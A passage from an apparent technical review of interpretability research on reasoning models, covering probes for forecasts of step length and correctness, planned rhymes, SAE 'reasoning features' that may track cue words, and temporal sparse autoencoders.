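| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 72.60 | 86.67 | 90.00 | 1 of 30 |
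| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 42.92 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 0 of 30 |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from voting itself. For the small models, the probe adds another 0.6 to 3.3 points. All six differences are positive, which would happen only once in 64 times if each sign were an independent coin flip, so the probe probably helps these models a little.

Confidence in any single row depends on how many answers the weighting changed. For Qwen on SVAMP, the net gain of ten correct answers would be hard to attribute to luck if the weighting corrected ten answers and made none wrong, but luck would be a plausible explanation if it corrected 25 and made 15 wrong. The choice of τ also matters. If the researchers chose it using the test problems, weighted voting could not have scored below majority voting, because the two are identical at τ = 0.

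Weighting did not improve the larger models' scores on four of the six tests. Yang and colleagues describe the rise from 86.67% to 90.00% on AIME 2024 as a substantial gain, but it amounts to one more problem solved. They attribute the lack of improvement elsewhere to the small model's limited capacity and to unfamiliar material. There may also have been little room for improvement, because weighting can help only if the right answer is among the 16 samples but loses the majority vote. That can't happen often for a model that already scores 95.60%.

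According to their slides, features learned on small models transfer to larger ones without further training. A gain of four problems across six tests is weak evidence for this. The experiments also compare weighted voting only with unweighted methods. It would be natural to try weights from a probe on the token-level codes on MATH-500, where those codes predicted correctness at least as well as SSAE's.

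## What a model encodes about a step before writing it

Suppose a model has written step 2 of the pen problem, and someone then changes the "42" to "32". SSAE would give the edited step a different code, and a good probe's prediction would change from correct to incorrect. But the edit can't change anything the model computed before it wrote the step. The probes' accuracy may therefore come entirely from the finished text, so it doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' inference that models have some awareness of a step's correctness before writing it.

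Their abstract makes the weaker claim that models partly know such properties "during generation". This could be true without any foresight. For example, a model that writes "32" and detects the mistake at the full stop can still correct it in the next step. A test for foresight has to use the activation or SAE code at the delimiter before the step, which for step 2 is the full stop of step 1.

### The first token

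A model certainly encodes a forecast of a step's first token, because it needs one in order to write. The output layer computes it from a single vector:

p = softmax(U · norm(x))

Here x is the activation after the last layer at the full stop of step 1, norm rescales it, and U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A probe with the same form and weights would recover the probabilities p exactly, so the useful test is how much of the forecast remains when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

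The substitution test gives a rough answer, and it also works at earlier layers, where the model hasn't finished computing the forecast. The largest extra loss that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured for a standard SAE was 0.238 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 1.27. If the openings of steps are typical, the pen example's first-token perplexity would rise from 2.8 to about 3.6 at worst, so the SAE would preserve most of the forecast.

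The average loss could hide a larger loss at the openings of steps, because only a small share of tokens come right after a delimiter. Even a small loss can change which opening is most probable. For example, if the reconstruction changed the probabilities of "After", "She" and "Then" from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37, the extra loss would be only 0.085 nats, about the average for Llama-3.1-8B, but "Then" would become the most probable opening. Measuring the loss at delimiters alone would be easy and more informative than the average.

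The forecast may not extend far beyond the first token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead as three models continued passages of general text. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. The probes had to choose from the whole vocabulary after training on only 1,000 passages, so they may have missed weak forecasts. Mathematical text may also be easier to predict. For example, the eighth token of step 2 is "60", which the model has just computed.

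### Length

A model can write the first word of a step without forecasting the step's length, so experiments are needed to find out whether it makes such a forecast. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for forecasts about whole responses. They saved a model's activations just before it produced the first token of its response, then let it write the response, always choosing the most probable token. They trained a small network to predict the response's token count from the saved activations. For mathematical problems, they also trained probes to predict the number of reasoning steps.

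In four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the actual response lengths and step counts. The correlations were weaker in the corresponding base models. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less accurately, and about 16 hidden units were enough for good results. These results are much better evidence of foresight than those from a probe on a finished step, because the model had not yet written any of the response.

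It's less clear that the model had planned the length. The question itself can indicate roughly how long the answer will be, since a request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date. A probe could predict the usual length from the kind of question, whether or not the model uses that information. A good control would be a probe on the question's text, or on the activations of a different model that reads the question but doesn't write the answer. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found affects what the model writes.

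They also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. So a probe can read information about length that the models don't report when asked this way.

A forecast made before the response may also need updating as the model writes. *How Much is Left?* (2026) separates an updated forecast from a simple countdown. One linear probe predicts the total length T̂ from the prompt's last token, and the countdown after position t is

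max(T̂ − t − 1, 0)

where t starts at 0. Another probe predicts the remaining length afresh from the activations at each position. If T̂ for the pen solution is 23, the countdown at the full stop of step 1 (t = 9) gives 13, the exact length of step 2. But if the model is now likely to add a check after step 2, only the probe that uses the current activations can raise its estimate. The paper concludes that models encode their remaining output length linearly.

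*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes to predict what fraction of its reasoning a model has completed. Activations at the current token contained this information, and adding vectors from the question didn't consistently help. The signal was weaker in longer solutions. At the full stop of step 1, the correct fraction is 10/23, or about 43%. The 10 counts text already written, but the 23 has to be predicted because it includes text still to come. If most solutions in a dataset have similar lengths, a probe can do well just by tracking position.

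All three studies predict the length of a response or a whole chain of thought. Predicting the length of a step would require a different label, the number of tokens until the next delimiter. A model could encode roughly how much it has left to write without encoding how that text will be divided into sentences.

### Correctness

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations before it responds predict whether its answer will be correct. They gave models multiple-choice questions on medicine and science and asked for an analysis before the choice. The probes predicted correctness better than random guessing, and about eight hidden units were enough.

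Here too, the probe may mainly be recognising the kind of question. A model that often gets questions about nerve damage wrong will probably get the next one wrong, so a probe that detects the topic can help decide when to trust an answer without foreseeing a particular mistake. If the model samples its tokens at random, it might write "42" in one attempt at step 2 and "32" in another, so an activation from before the step can at best contain the probability of each.

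Dong and colleagues also applied these probes at points throughout the medical answers. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with a plan, then writing more locally, then having a clearer plan again. But they trained the probes on activations from before the response, so the dip might mean only that the model represents the same information differently in the middle of an answer. Probes trained at each point would distinguish between these explanations.

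Other recent probes use activations recorded after the model starts reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Zhang and colleagues probed reasoning traces in 2025 for whether the model's own answer was correct. Such a probe can use any mistake already in the trace, so its success isn't evidence that the model foresaw it.

The 2026 paper instead copies an activation from a chain of thought into a run where the model answers directly, and trains a linear probe to predict whether this will produce the right answer. On average, copying produced the right answer for 17% of the activations from a Llama model and 28% of those from a Qwen model. These activations also come from tokens the model has already written. But the paper's data split would suit a test of forecasts, because it puts all activations from one question in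 the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe could detect the pen problem from step 1 and predict a right answer only because most solutions to that problem in its training data were right.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model has no answer yet, has a provisional one or has settled on its final one. The probe reads activations at the last token of each sentence and of a few preceding sentences. It uses nothing from later sentences, so it is suitable for forecasting and could run while the model is writing. The model can settle on a wrong answer, so these predictions don't show whether its reasoning is correct. But the same probe could learn to predict whether the next sentence will be correct if researchers changed the labels.

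### Planned rhymes

These probes use raw activations, so they can't show whether an SAE's features contain the forecasts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model chose "rabbit" only on reaching the end of the line or already represented the word when it began the line.

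The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe part of the model's computation. In the cross-layer version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Like a token-level SAE, the transcoder has a separate set of feature strengths at each token.

At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce that word at the end of the line. They also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" earlier in the line.

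To test this, the researchers changed the features while the model wrote. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" at different tokens, but this changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line ending in "fall", it wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which no longer rhymes.

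This is strong evidence that features at a single token can influence a whole line the model hasn't written yet. But the features represent a possible last word of the line, not its length or quality. The closest equivalent in the pen problem would be a feature for "42" at the full stop of step 1 that leads the model to write "60 − 18". Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack some of the features, or that the model may not always plan.

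Other models seem to plan differently. Ma and Rui had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete 1,200 couplets, then trained linear probes to predict the final rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest models, probes at the line break did much better than probes at later tokens. In the Gemma family, their lead over probes at the first token of the new line grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

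They then copied the activation at the line break from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another. In the largest Gemma model, the new line took the copied rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the copied activation had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme from it. Copying the activation at the last word of the first line worked well in both models. Both therefore seem to attend to that word when generating the rhyme, and the information at the line break may be a by-product of attention.

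The experiment doesn't rule out that Qwen and Llama also use the line break. When the researchers changed the activation at the line break, the original rhyming word was still in the text, and the models may have relied on the word when it conflicted with the changed activation. The 63% is also imprecise (95% interval 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of couplets. But the contrast between the models is large, and an experiment with steering vectors gave the same result.

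*What's the plan?* (2026) tested many more models and found that steering could change both the rhyme a model writes and its answer to a question. According to Ma and Rui, it also found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word of the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if it causes a particular later word or idea and also shapes the text leading up to it. They found features in Qwen-3 models that meet this standard in simple cases, such as a feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" instead of "a". On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Decoding a rhyme from a model's activations at the line break is therefore not enough to show that the model has planned the line. Similarly, predicting a step's length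 with a probe on the preceding full stop is not enough to show that the model has planned the step.

### Counting towards a line break

Gurnee and colleagues' study of character counts provides evidence about length itself, because the model uses the count to decide whether the next word fits on the line. In one example, lines were limited to 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more, including the space and the full stop, so the model had to start a new line.

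The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for the activations of several layers together. With its help, the researchers worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes the decision:

1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The ten features for the character count represent the result.
2. Separate features at each line break represent the length of the line that has just ended.
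3. Other attention heads compare the current count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how many characters remain.
4. The model combines this estimate with the length of the word it expects to write. If the word is too long, a "break predictor" feature makes a new line more likely.

The features at the line break are especially relevant to reasoning steps because they represent the length of a whole line, which may contain a dozen tokens, at the single token that ends it. A comparable feature at the full stop of step 2 would represent the length of that step. This token-level feature would capture a property of the whole step, though only after the step had been written.

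The estimate of the remaining characters is closer to a forecast, because it limits how much the model can still write on the line. To test whether the model uses its counts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that contain the character count. This greatly increased the prediction loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Removing the dimensions for the remaining characters had the same effect, and changing the estimate in those dimensions changed the probability of a line break.

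The researchers first tried to understand the task with probes and by copying activations, but made little progress. They had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The features helped them find the right quantities to probe. Comparing probe scores may not show this advantage of dictionaries, because researchers must already know what to look for when they train a probe.

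Crosscoders and transcoders differ from plain SAEs, so a plain SAE might not find the same features. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this by examining published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 on 1,000 web documents divided into lines of up to 150 characters. It found features that respond to particular positions in a line. One Llama feature was strongest at around 62 characters. In each model, the peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position together covered almost the whole line.

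They also projected the average activation for each position onto the directions of the selected features. For Llama and Gemma, the resulting curve nearly matched the curve of the full activations. This shows that the dictionary contains suitable directions for the count, but not that the SAE's code preserves the count, because the projection uses the original activation and skips the encoder's cut-off. The researchers also didn't change the features to see whether the line breaks moved, so the causal evidence still comes from Claude.

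### The missing experiment

To find out whether token-level features contain forecasts about reasoning steps, we would need to compare SAE codes with raw activations at the delimiter before each step, using the same labels for both. Yang and colleagues didn't do this. The experiment could work as follows:

1. An unmodified model writes solutions to many problems. At each delimiter, the researchers save its activation, a token-level SAE's code and the SAE's reconstruction of the activation.
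2. They sample many possible next steps from each delimiter and record each step's first token, length and correctness.
3. They train probes on all three kinds of vector, tune each probe separately, and keep all the steps from one problem together in either the training or the test data.
4. They repeat the comparison at the last token of the step, where the vectors can contain a record of the same properties.

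Sampling several next steps from the same delimiter would show how accurate a forecast made there can be. Suppose step lengths have a standard deviation of 5 tokens overall and 4 tokens among steps sampled from the same delimiter. Then even a perfect forecast can explain only 1 − 16/25 = 36% of the variance in length. Explaining 30% would be a very good result for a probe at the delimiter, but a poor one for a probe at the end of the step.

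Probing the reconstruction too would help distinguish lost information from a weak probe. Because the decoder is linear apart from its offset, any linear probe on the reconstruction has an equivalent linear probe on the code. If the probe on the reconstruction works and the probe on the code fails, the code must contain the information, and the likely problem is how the probe on the code was trained. If a probe on the raw activations works but the other two fail, the SAE has probably lost the information or made it harder to read. If all three fail, the experiment gives no evidence that the SAE is at fault.

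The researchers would also need simple baselines, such as the number of steps so far, the lengths of those steps and the model's next-token probabilities. If "Therefore" has a high probability, for instance, the next step may well be short and state the answer. A length probe would have to outperform a baseline that uses only these probabilities before its success could count as evidence that the model encodes a separate forecast of length.

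## Whether token-level reasoning features track reasoning or cue words

After solving the pen problem, a model might write "Wait, did she give the pens away first?" The function of this step is to question the earlier plan, and it contains a word that often goes with that function. A token-level feature that is active at "Wait" could be tracking either one. We can only tell which from steps where the word and the function come apart:

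| Step | Contains "wait" | Questions the earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, did she give the pens away first?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Ana had to wait for the boxes." | Yes | No |
| "The subtraction above used the wrong number of pens." | No | Yes |
| "After giving away 18, she has 60 − 18 = 42." | No | No |

Studies of "reasoning features" usually choose them by comparing text that has both the words and the functions of reasoning with text that has neither. This comparison can't distinguish features that track the words from features that track the functions.

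### Choosing features with a list of words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to write long chains of thought from the output of DeepSeek's R1. Their method starts from a list of reasoning words. They took words that R1 uses much more often than ordinary written solutions to the same problems do, removed those common in books, and picked ten of the rest by hand. These words, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration.

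They then gave each feature a score:

ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 (only one of them) to 1 (all equally).

Suppose a feature has a share of 0.002 near the cue words and 0.0005 elsewhere. With H = 0.9, its score is about 0.0014. If it were active only around "wait", H would be 0 and the score would be −0.0005. The score therefore gives low values to features that respond to a single word, but a feature that responds to hesitant wording in general would score very high, whether or not the model reconsiders anything.

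Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 features with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each of these on MATH-500 by adding the feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points.

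They tested the best nine features on more benchmarks, along with feature 3942, which shortened the model's reasoning. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy based on a majority vote of four solutions and average length, in thousands of tokens, in brackets. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

| Feature added | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
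| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 16441 | 60.0 (14.0) | 95.0 (4.1) | 54.0 (8.3) |
| 4395 | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

The largest gain was four more problems solved out of 30, on AIME. The gains on MATH-500 partly reflect selection, because the researchers chose the features using that benchmark. But six of the seven features with published results improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, which would be surprising if steering did nothing useful.

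The steering results still don't establish whether these features represent reflection. A feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could improve its answers, because a model that has written "wait" is likely to check its work. A good control would raise the probability of the cue words directly until they appear as often as they do under steering. The benefit doesn't come only from writing more, because steering feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME with slightly shorter reasoning.

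Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in SAEs at different stages of training. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other SAE. They found none in an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary text, and only 4% after training that SAE further on reasoning traces. When they trained the SAE using both the reasoning model and the traces, they found 51% or 60%, depending on which they introduced first.

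If the features responded only to words, more of them might appear when the base model reads traces full of those words. But the 46 features came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model and reasoning traces, so they should match best under those conditions anyway. Comparing their match rates with those of randomly chosen features would show how much of the difference is specific to reasoning.

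### Inserting a feature's strongest tokens

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such features respond to words. Their main experiments used three layers each of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Galichin and colleagues' SAE. They repeated the tests on one middle layer each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

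The reasoning text came from two datasets. s1K-1.1 has chains of thought for 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry covers about 6,000 questions on many subjects. The text without reasoning came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. The samples were 1,000 texts from each source, each limited to 64 tokens.

For every feature, they recorded the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average for reasoning text and the average for other text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the largest d for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The average d of these features was between 0.675 and 1.043 in the main experiments, so the features separated the two kinds of text.

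The researchers then found the tokens on which each feature was most active on average. They inserted three of these tokens, or a few short sequences, into passages from the Pile and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight insertion methods and used the one with the largest effect. They classed a feature as at least weakly token-driven if d between the altered and unaltered passages was 0.2 or more.

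They also classed a feature as highly token-dependent if its 30 strongest tokens accounted for more than half of its total activation. The table gives the percentage of the 100 features that met each criterion.

| Model and layer | Highly token-dependent, s1K | Highly token-dependent, General Inquiry | Token-driven, s1K | Token-driven, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 41 | 73 | 79 | 83 |
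| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 30 | 73 | 45 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 41 | 78 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 32 | 63 | 90 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 47 | 69 | 90 | 78 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 48 | 71 | 89 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 52 | 69 | 77 | 59 |

The two measures often give different results. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, only 32% of the features from s1K were highly token-dependent, but 90% responded to inserted tokens. This can happen when a feature responds to hundreds of different words, because no 30 of them dominate but inserting any three can still activate the feature.

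"Token-driven" also includes effects with a d of only 0.2, which is small by the usual convention. A few tokens have some effect on most of the features in the main experiments, but if we count only large effects (a d of 0.8 or more), the share of token-driven features falls to between 23% and 66% in those experiments, and to between 1% and 8% in the two Gemma-2 models.

Ma and colleagues also compared activation strengths for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K. The mean over features was 416.5 in ordinary passages, 549.8 after token insertion and 558.3 in reasoning text, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. But a few very strong features can dominate a mean. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so insertion closed only about 36% of the gap between medians.

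Even if inserting a cue word strongly activates a feature, that doesn't prove the feature only detects words. If someone inserts "Wait" into a news story, the model's activation may contain a reasonable prediction that the writer is about to reconsider something, and a real feature for reconsidering could respond to that prediction. It would be more informative to test the feature on text that reconsiders something without using the cue word.

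### One feature through the whole test

For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for two kinds of counterexamples. False positives are texts without reasoning that raise the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. False negatives are paraphrases of reasoning text that keep the meaning but reduce the activation to below 5% of that maximum. Gemini proposed an explanation of the feature, wrote five candidates of each kind, received the measured activations and tried again, for up to ten rounds or until it had three successes of each kind.

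Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B is a clear example. It went through the test as follows:

1. **Selection.** The feature was among the 100 that best separated General Inquiry's reasoning from ordinary text. It was strongly active in a solution that works out how many marbles Olivia has if she starts with 7 and finds 2 more.
2. **Insertion.** Adding its strongest tokens to ordinary passages had little or no effect, so the researchers classed it as context-dependent.
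3. **Explanation.** Gemini concluded that it responds to "I" in the phrase "First, I need to".
4. **False positives.** The feature was just as active, at about 677, when someone first needed to wipe a table or put on a coat.
5. **False negatives.** It was almost inactive when a paraphrase simply noted Olivia's 7 marbles, added 2 and gave the total of 9.

The insertion test missed a feature that responds to a fixed phrase, presumably because the inserted fragments did not recreate enough of the phrase. A feature classed as "context-dependent" may therefore still depend only on wording.

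Ma and colleagues examined 248 features this way in the main experiments, and none passed. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning. None of the 117 features from the other three models passed either.

### How strict the test is

The search for counterexamples is a demanding test. With ten rounds of five candidates, a feature could fail the test because of three paraphrases even if it responded correctly to the other 47. But the researchers found that 75% of features failed within two rounds, so at least three of at most ten candidates of each kind must have worked as counterexamples. Gemini chose these candidates to make the feature fail, so their success rate doesn't measure how often the feature would fail on ordinary text.

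It would help to run the same test on a feature or probe that we have good reason to believe tracks something abstract. If that feature or probe also failed, the test would be too strict to distinguish good features from bad ones.

The paraphrases can also change a step's function. The original marble solution announces what the writer needs to work out, which is planning, while the paraphrase just does the addition, which is computing. A feature that tracked planning perfectly should be active in the original but not in the paraphrase. It should also be active in the example about wiping the table, which is a plan but not a mathematical one. Feature 4010's counterexamples are therefore good evidence that it doesn't track mathematical reasoning, but weaker evidence that it doesn't track planning.

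Feature 13167, from the same SAE, is a better example. It also responds to "First, I need to", but it stayed almost inactive on a paraphrase that began by proposing to evaluate the main aspects of language models. The paraphrase still opens with a plan, so the feature seems to depend on the phrase rather than on planning.

Most of the published examples come from this one combination of model, layer and dataset, and they mostly concern planning phrases, so they provide less evidence about backtracking. A 64-token passage is also short for studying backtracking, because the abandoned plan may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

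Ma and colleagues did not test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues picked by hand. They used the same SAE for the DeepSeek model but selected features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. Their results make it more likely that the 46 features also depend on wording, since ReasonScore is based on words. Running the paraphrase test on those features, including feature 61104, would settle this more directly.

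The two steering experiments don't settle it either. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three features:

| Feature added | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

Their abstract describes these changes as minimal, but steering feature 1053 lowered GPQA accuracy by 24 points, to 13.6%. Chance is 25% on these four-option questions, so the steering probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. Galichin and colleagues used a different model and tested 46 features to find the best nine, so the poor results from three features in Gemma don't contradict theirs.

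### Why sparsity could favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this problem. It resembles the earlier argument about features that are weak at every token, except that here the signal is spread over many directions at a single token. They write the activation of a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between ways of expressing the same reasoning. It is random, with its strength spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to each other and to v₁. The expected squared length of b·g is b².

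Suppose that the SAE's dictionary already contains all k directions. As before, the sparsity penalty takes λ/2 off every strength and removes any smaller ones, so the code keeps the cue at strength a − λ/2. The expected squared strength that it keeps from b·g is at most

b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ is the standard normal density. This bound falls very quickly as k grows.

For example, let a = b = 3 and λ = 2, so the cue and the rest of the signal are equally strong overall. The code keeps the cue at strength 2, or 44% of its squared strength. It keeps about 15% of the rest's squared strength if the rest is spread over 9 directions, and about 0.04% if it is spread over 81. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. An SAE that allows k active features can keep only a small fraction of a signal spread over many more than k directions.

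The proof shows how an SAE could lose most of the signal even with a perfect dictionary. But it assumes that different expressions of the same reasoning share only the cue. If a model also had one stable direction for "I am abandoning the earlier plan", the penalty would affect that direction exactly as it affects the cue, and the code would keep it if it were strong enough. The theorem doesn't establish whether models have such directions, which has to be tested empirically. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

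Their conclusion also covers only single features selected by comparing activations. The results don't show whether some features combine a cue with part of the reasoning, or whether several features together represent a function, as the ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do for character counts.

### When cue words are also the measure

The same difficulty arises in a later study when researchers measure the effect of changing a feature. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B when it wrote a chain of thought and when they made it answer directly. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each mode and examined the features with the largest total activation.

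One of these, feature 4416, activated on phrases such as "Let's see" and when the model noticed that an approach wasn't working. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a monitor of reasoning, but it also activated during routine calculation, such as squaring 8.97. They don't describe a test that inserts or removes the cue words.

They then suppressed three features while the model wrote its chain of thought. They measured "metacognitive density" by counting 16 expressions, including "wait", "hmm" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens:

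| Feature suppressed | Change in metacognitive density | Change in output length |
|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.17 | +454% |
| 4416 | −19.38 | +410% |
| 8893 | −4.33 | +107% |

Suppressing feature 4416 made the model write fewer of these expressions. Suppressing either a feature for the expressions or a feature for monitoring would have that effect, so the measure can't distinguish them. The model also became very repetitive and almost always failed to put its final answer in the required format. Features with the largest total activation may be important for writing any text. Suppressing equally active features that don't seem related to reasoning would show how much of the damage is specific to feature 4416.

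### Sequences and combinations of features

A step's function might also depend on the order in which features occur. Zhao and colleagues grouped the token codes of mathematical solutions into clusters and counted how often a token in one cluster followed a token in another. They gave a new text a high score if its transitions between clusters were common in those solutions. For one model, the average score per token was 74.02 on GSM8K, 43.47 on a set of programming problems and 5.27 on Wikipedia.

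These scores may reflect notation more than reasoning, because equations such as "5 × 12 = 60" have nearly the same sequence of symbols in every solution. The score also uses only pairs of neighbouring tokens. If every token stayed in the same cluster, swapping the two steps of the pen solution would change only one of its 22 transitions, even though the solution would no longer make sense.

Combinations of features within a code are easier to test. Researchers could label steps by function, train a probe on many token-level features, and evaluate it on steps where cue words don't indicate the function. Wang and colleagues run a related test on SAEs trained on whole passages, in which they remove cue words. Researchers can also look for reflection features at the delimiter before a step, where features can't yet respond to the step's own cue words.

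## Keeping one code per token but training across tokens

An ordinary SAE learns from each activation separately, so nothing in its training specifically encourages similar codes for neighbouring tokens. Researchers can change this while keeping one code per token, either by adding a loss term that compares neighbouring codes or by letting the SAE use earlier activations when it encodes the current one.

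### Making neighbouring codes agree

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the idea that the meaning of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. They split the dictionary into a high-level group, with 20% of the features, and a low-level group with the rest. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level features must reconstruct the activation alone, and then all the features must reconstruct it together. A third term applies only to the high-level group:

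loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + α · (contrastive term)

To compute this term, they take a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code at the later token of pair i and the one at the earlier token of pair j. It is 1 if the two codes are proportional and 0 if they share no active feature. Pair i contributes

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

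The contrastive term averages this over the batch, then adds the same average computed from the side of the earlier tokens.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs, one from the pen solution ("has", "60") and one from a recipe. The contribution of "60" depends on how similar its code is to the code at "has" and to the code at the recipe's earlier token:

| Similarity to "has" | Similarity to the recipe | Contribution to the loss |
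|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The last row shows why the comparison with other texts matters. An SAE could make neighbouring codes identical by giving every token in every text the same high-level code, but the contrastive term would then make the loss high. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced that term with a simple penalty on differences between neighbours, five-feature probes became 7 points less accurate at recognising a text's subject.

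### What the high-level features contain

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. They probed the codes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, for the subject of the question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the first two and about as well on the third.

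The Temporal SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the other SAEs. It explained 94% of the variance in Pythia's activations and 75% in Gemma's, and the others explained at most one percentage point more.

The high-level and low-level groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Information about parts of speech was spread equally between them, probably because the high-level features also have to reconstruct each activation on their own. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that signals along high-level directions didn't clearly last longer than those along low-level ones. They also remeasured how sharply features change between neighbouring tokens, where lower values mean smoother features. For Gemma, both papers report 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level one. For Pythia,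 the papers disagree about which group is smoother. Bhalla and colleagues report 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level one, while Luo and colleagues report 0.18 and 0.11.

### Why smoothness may not help with steps

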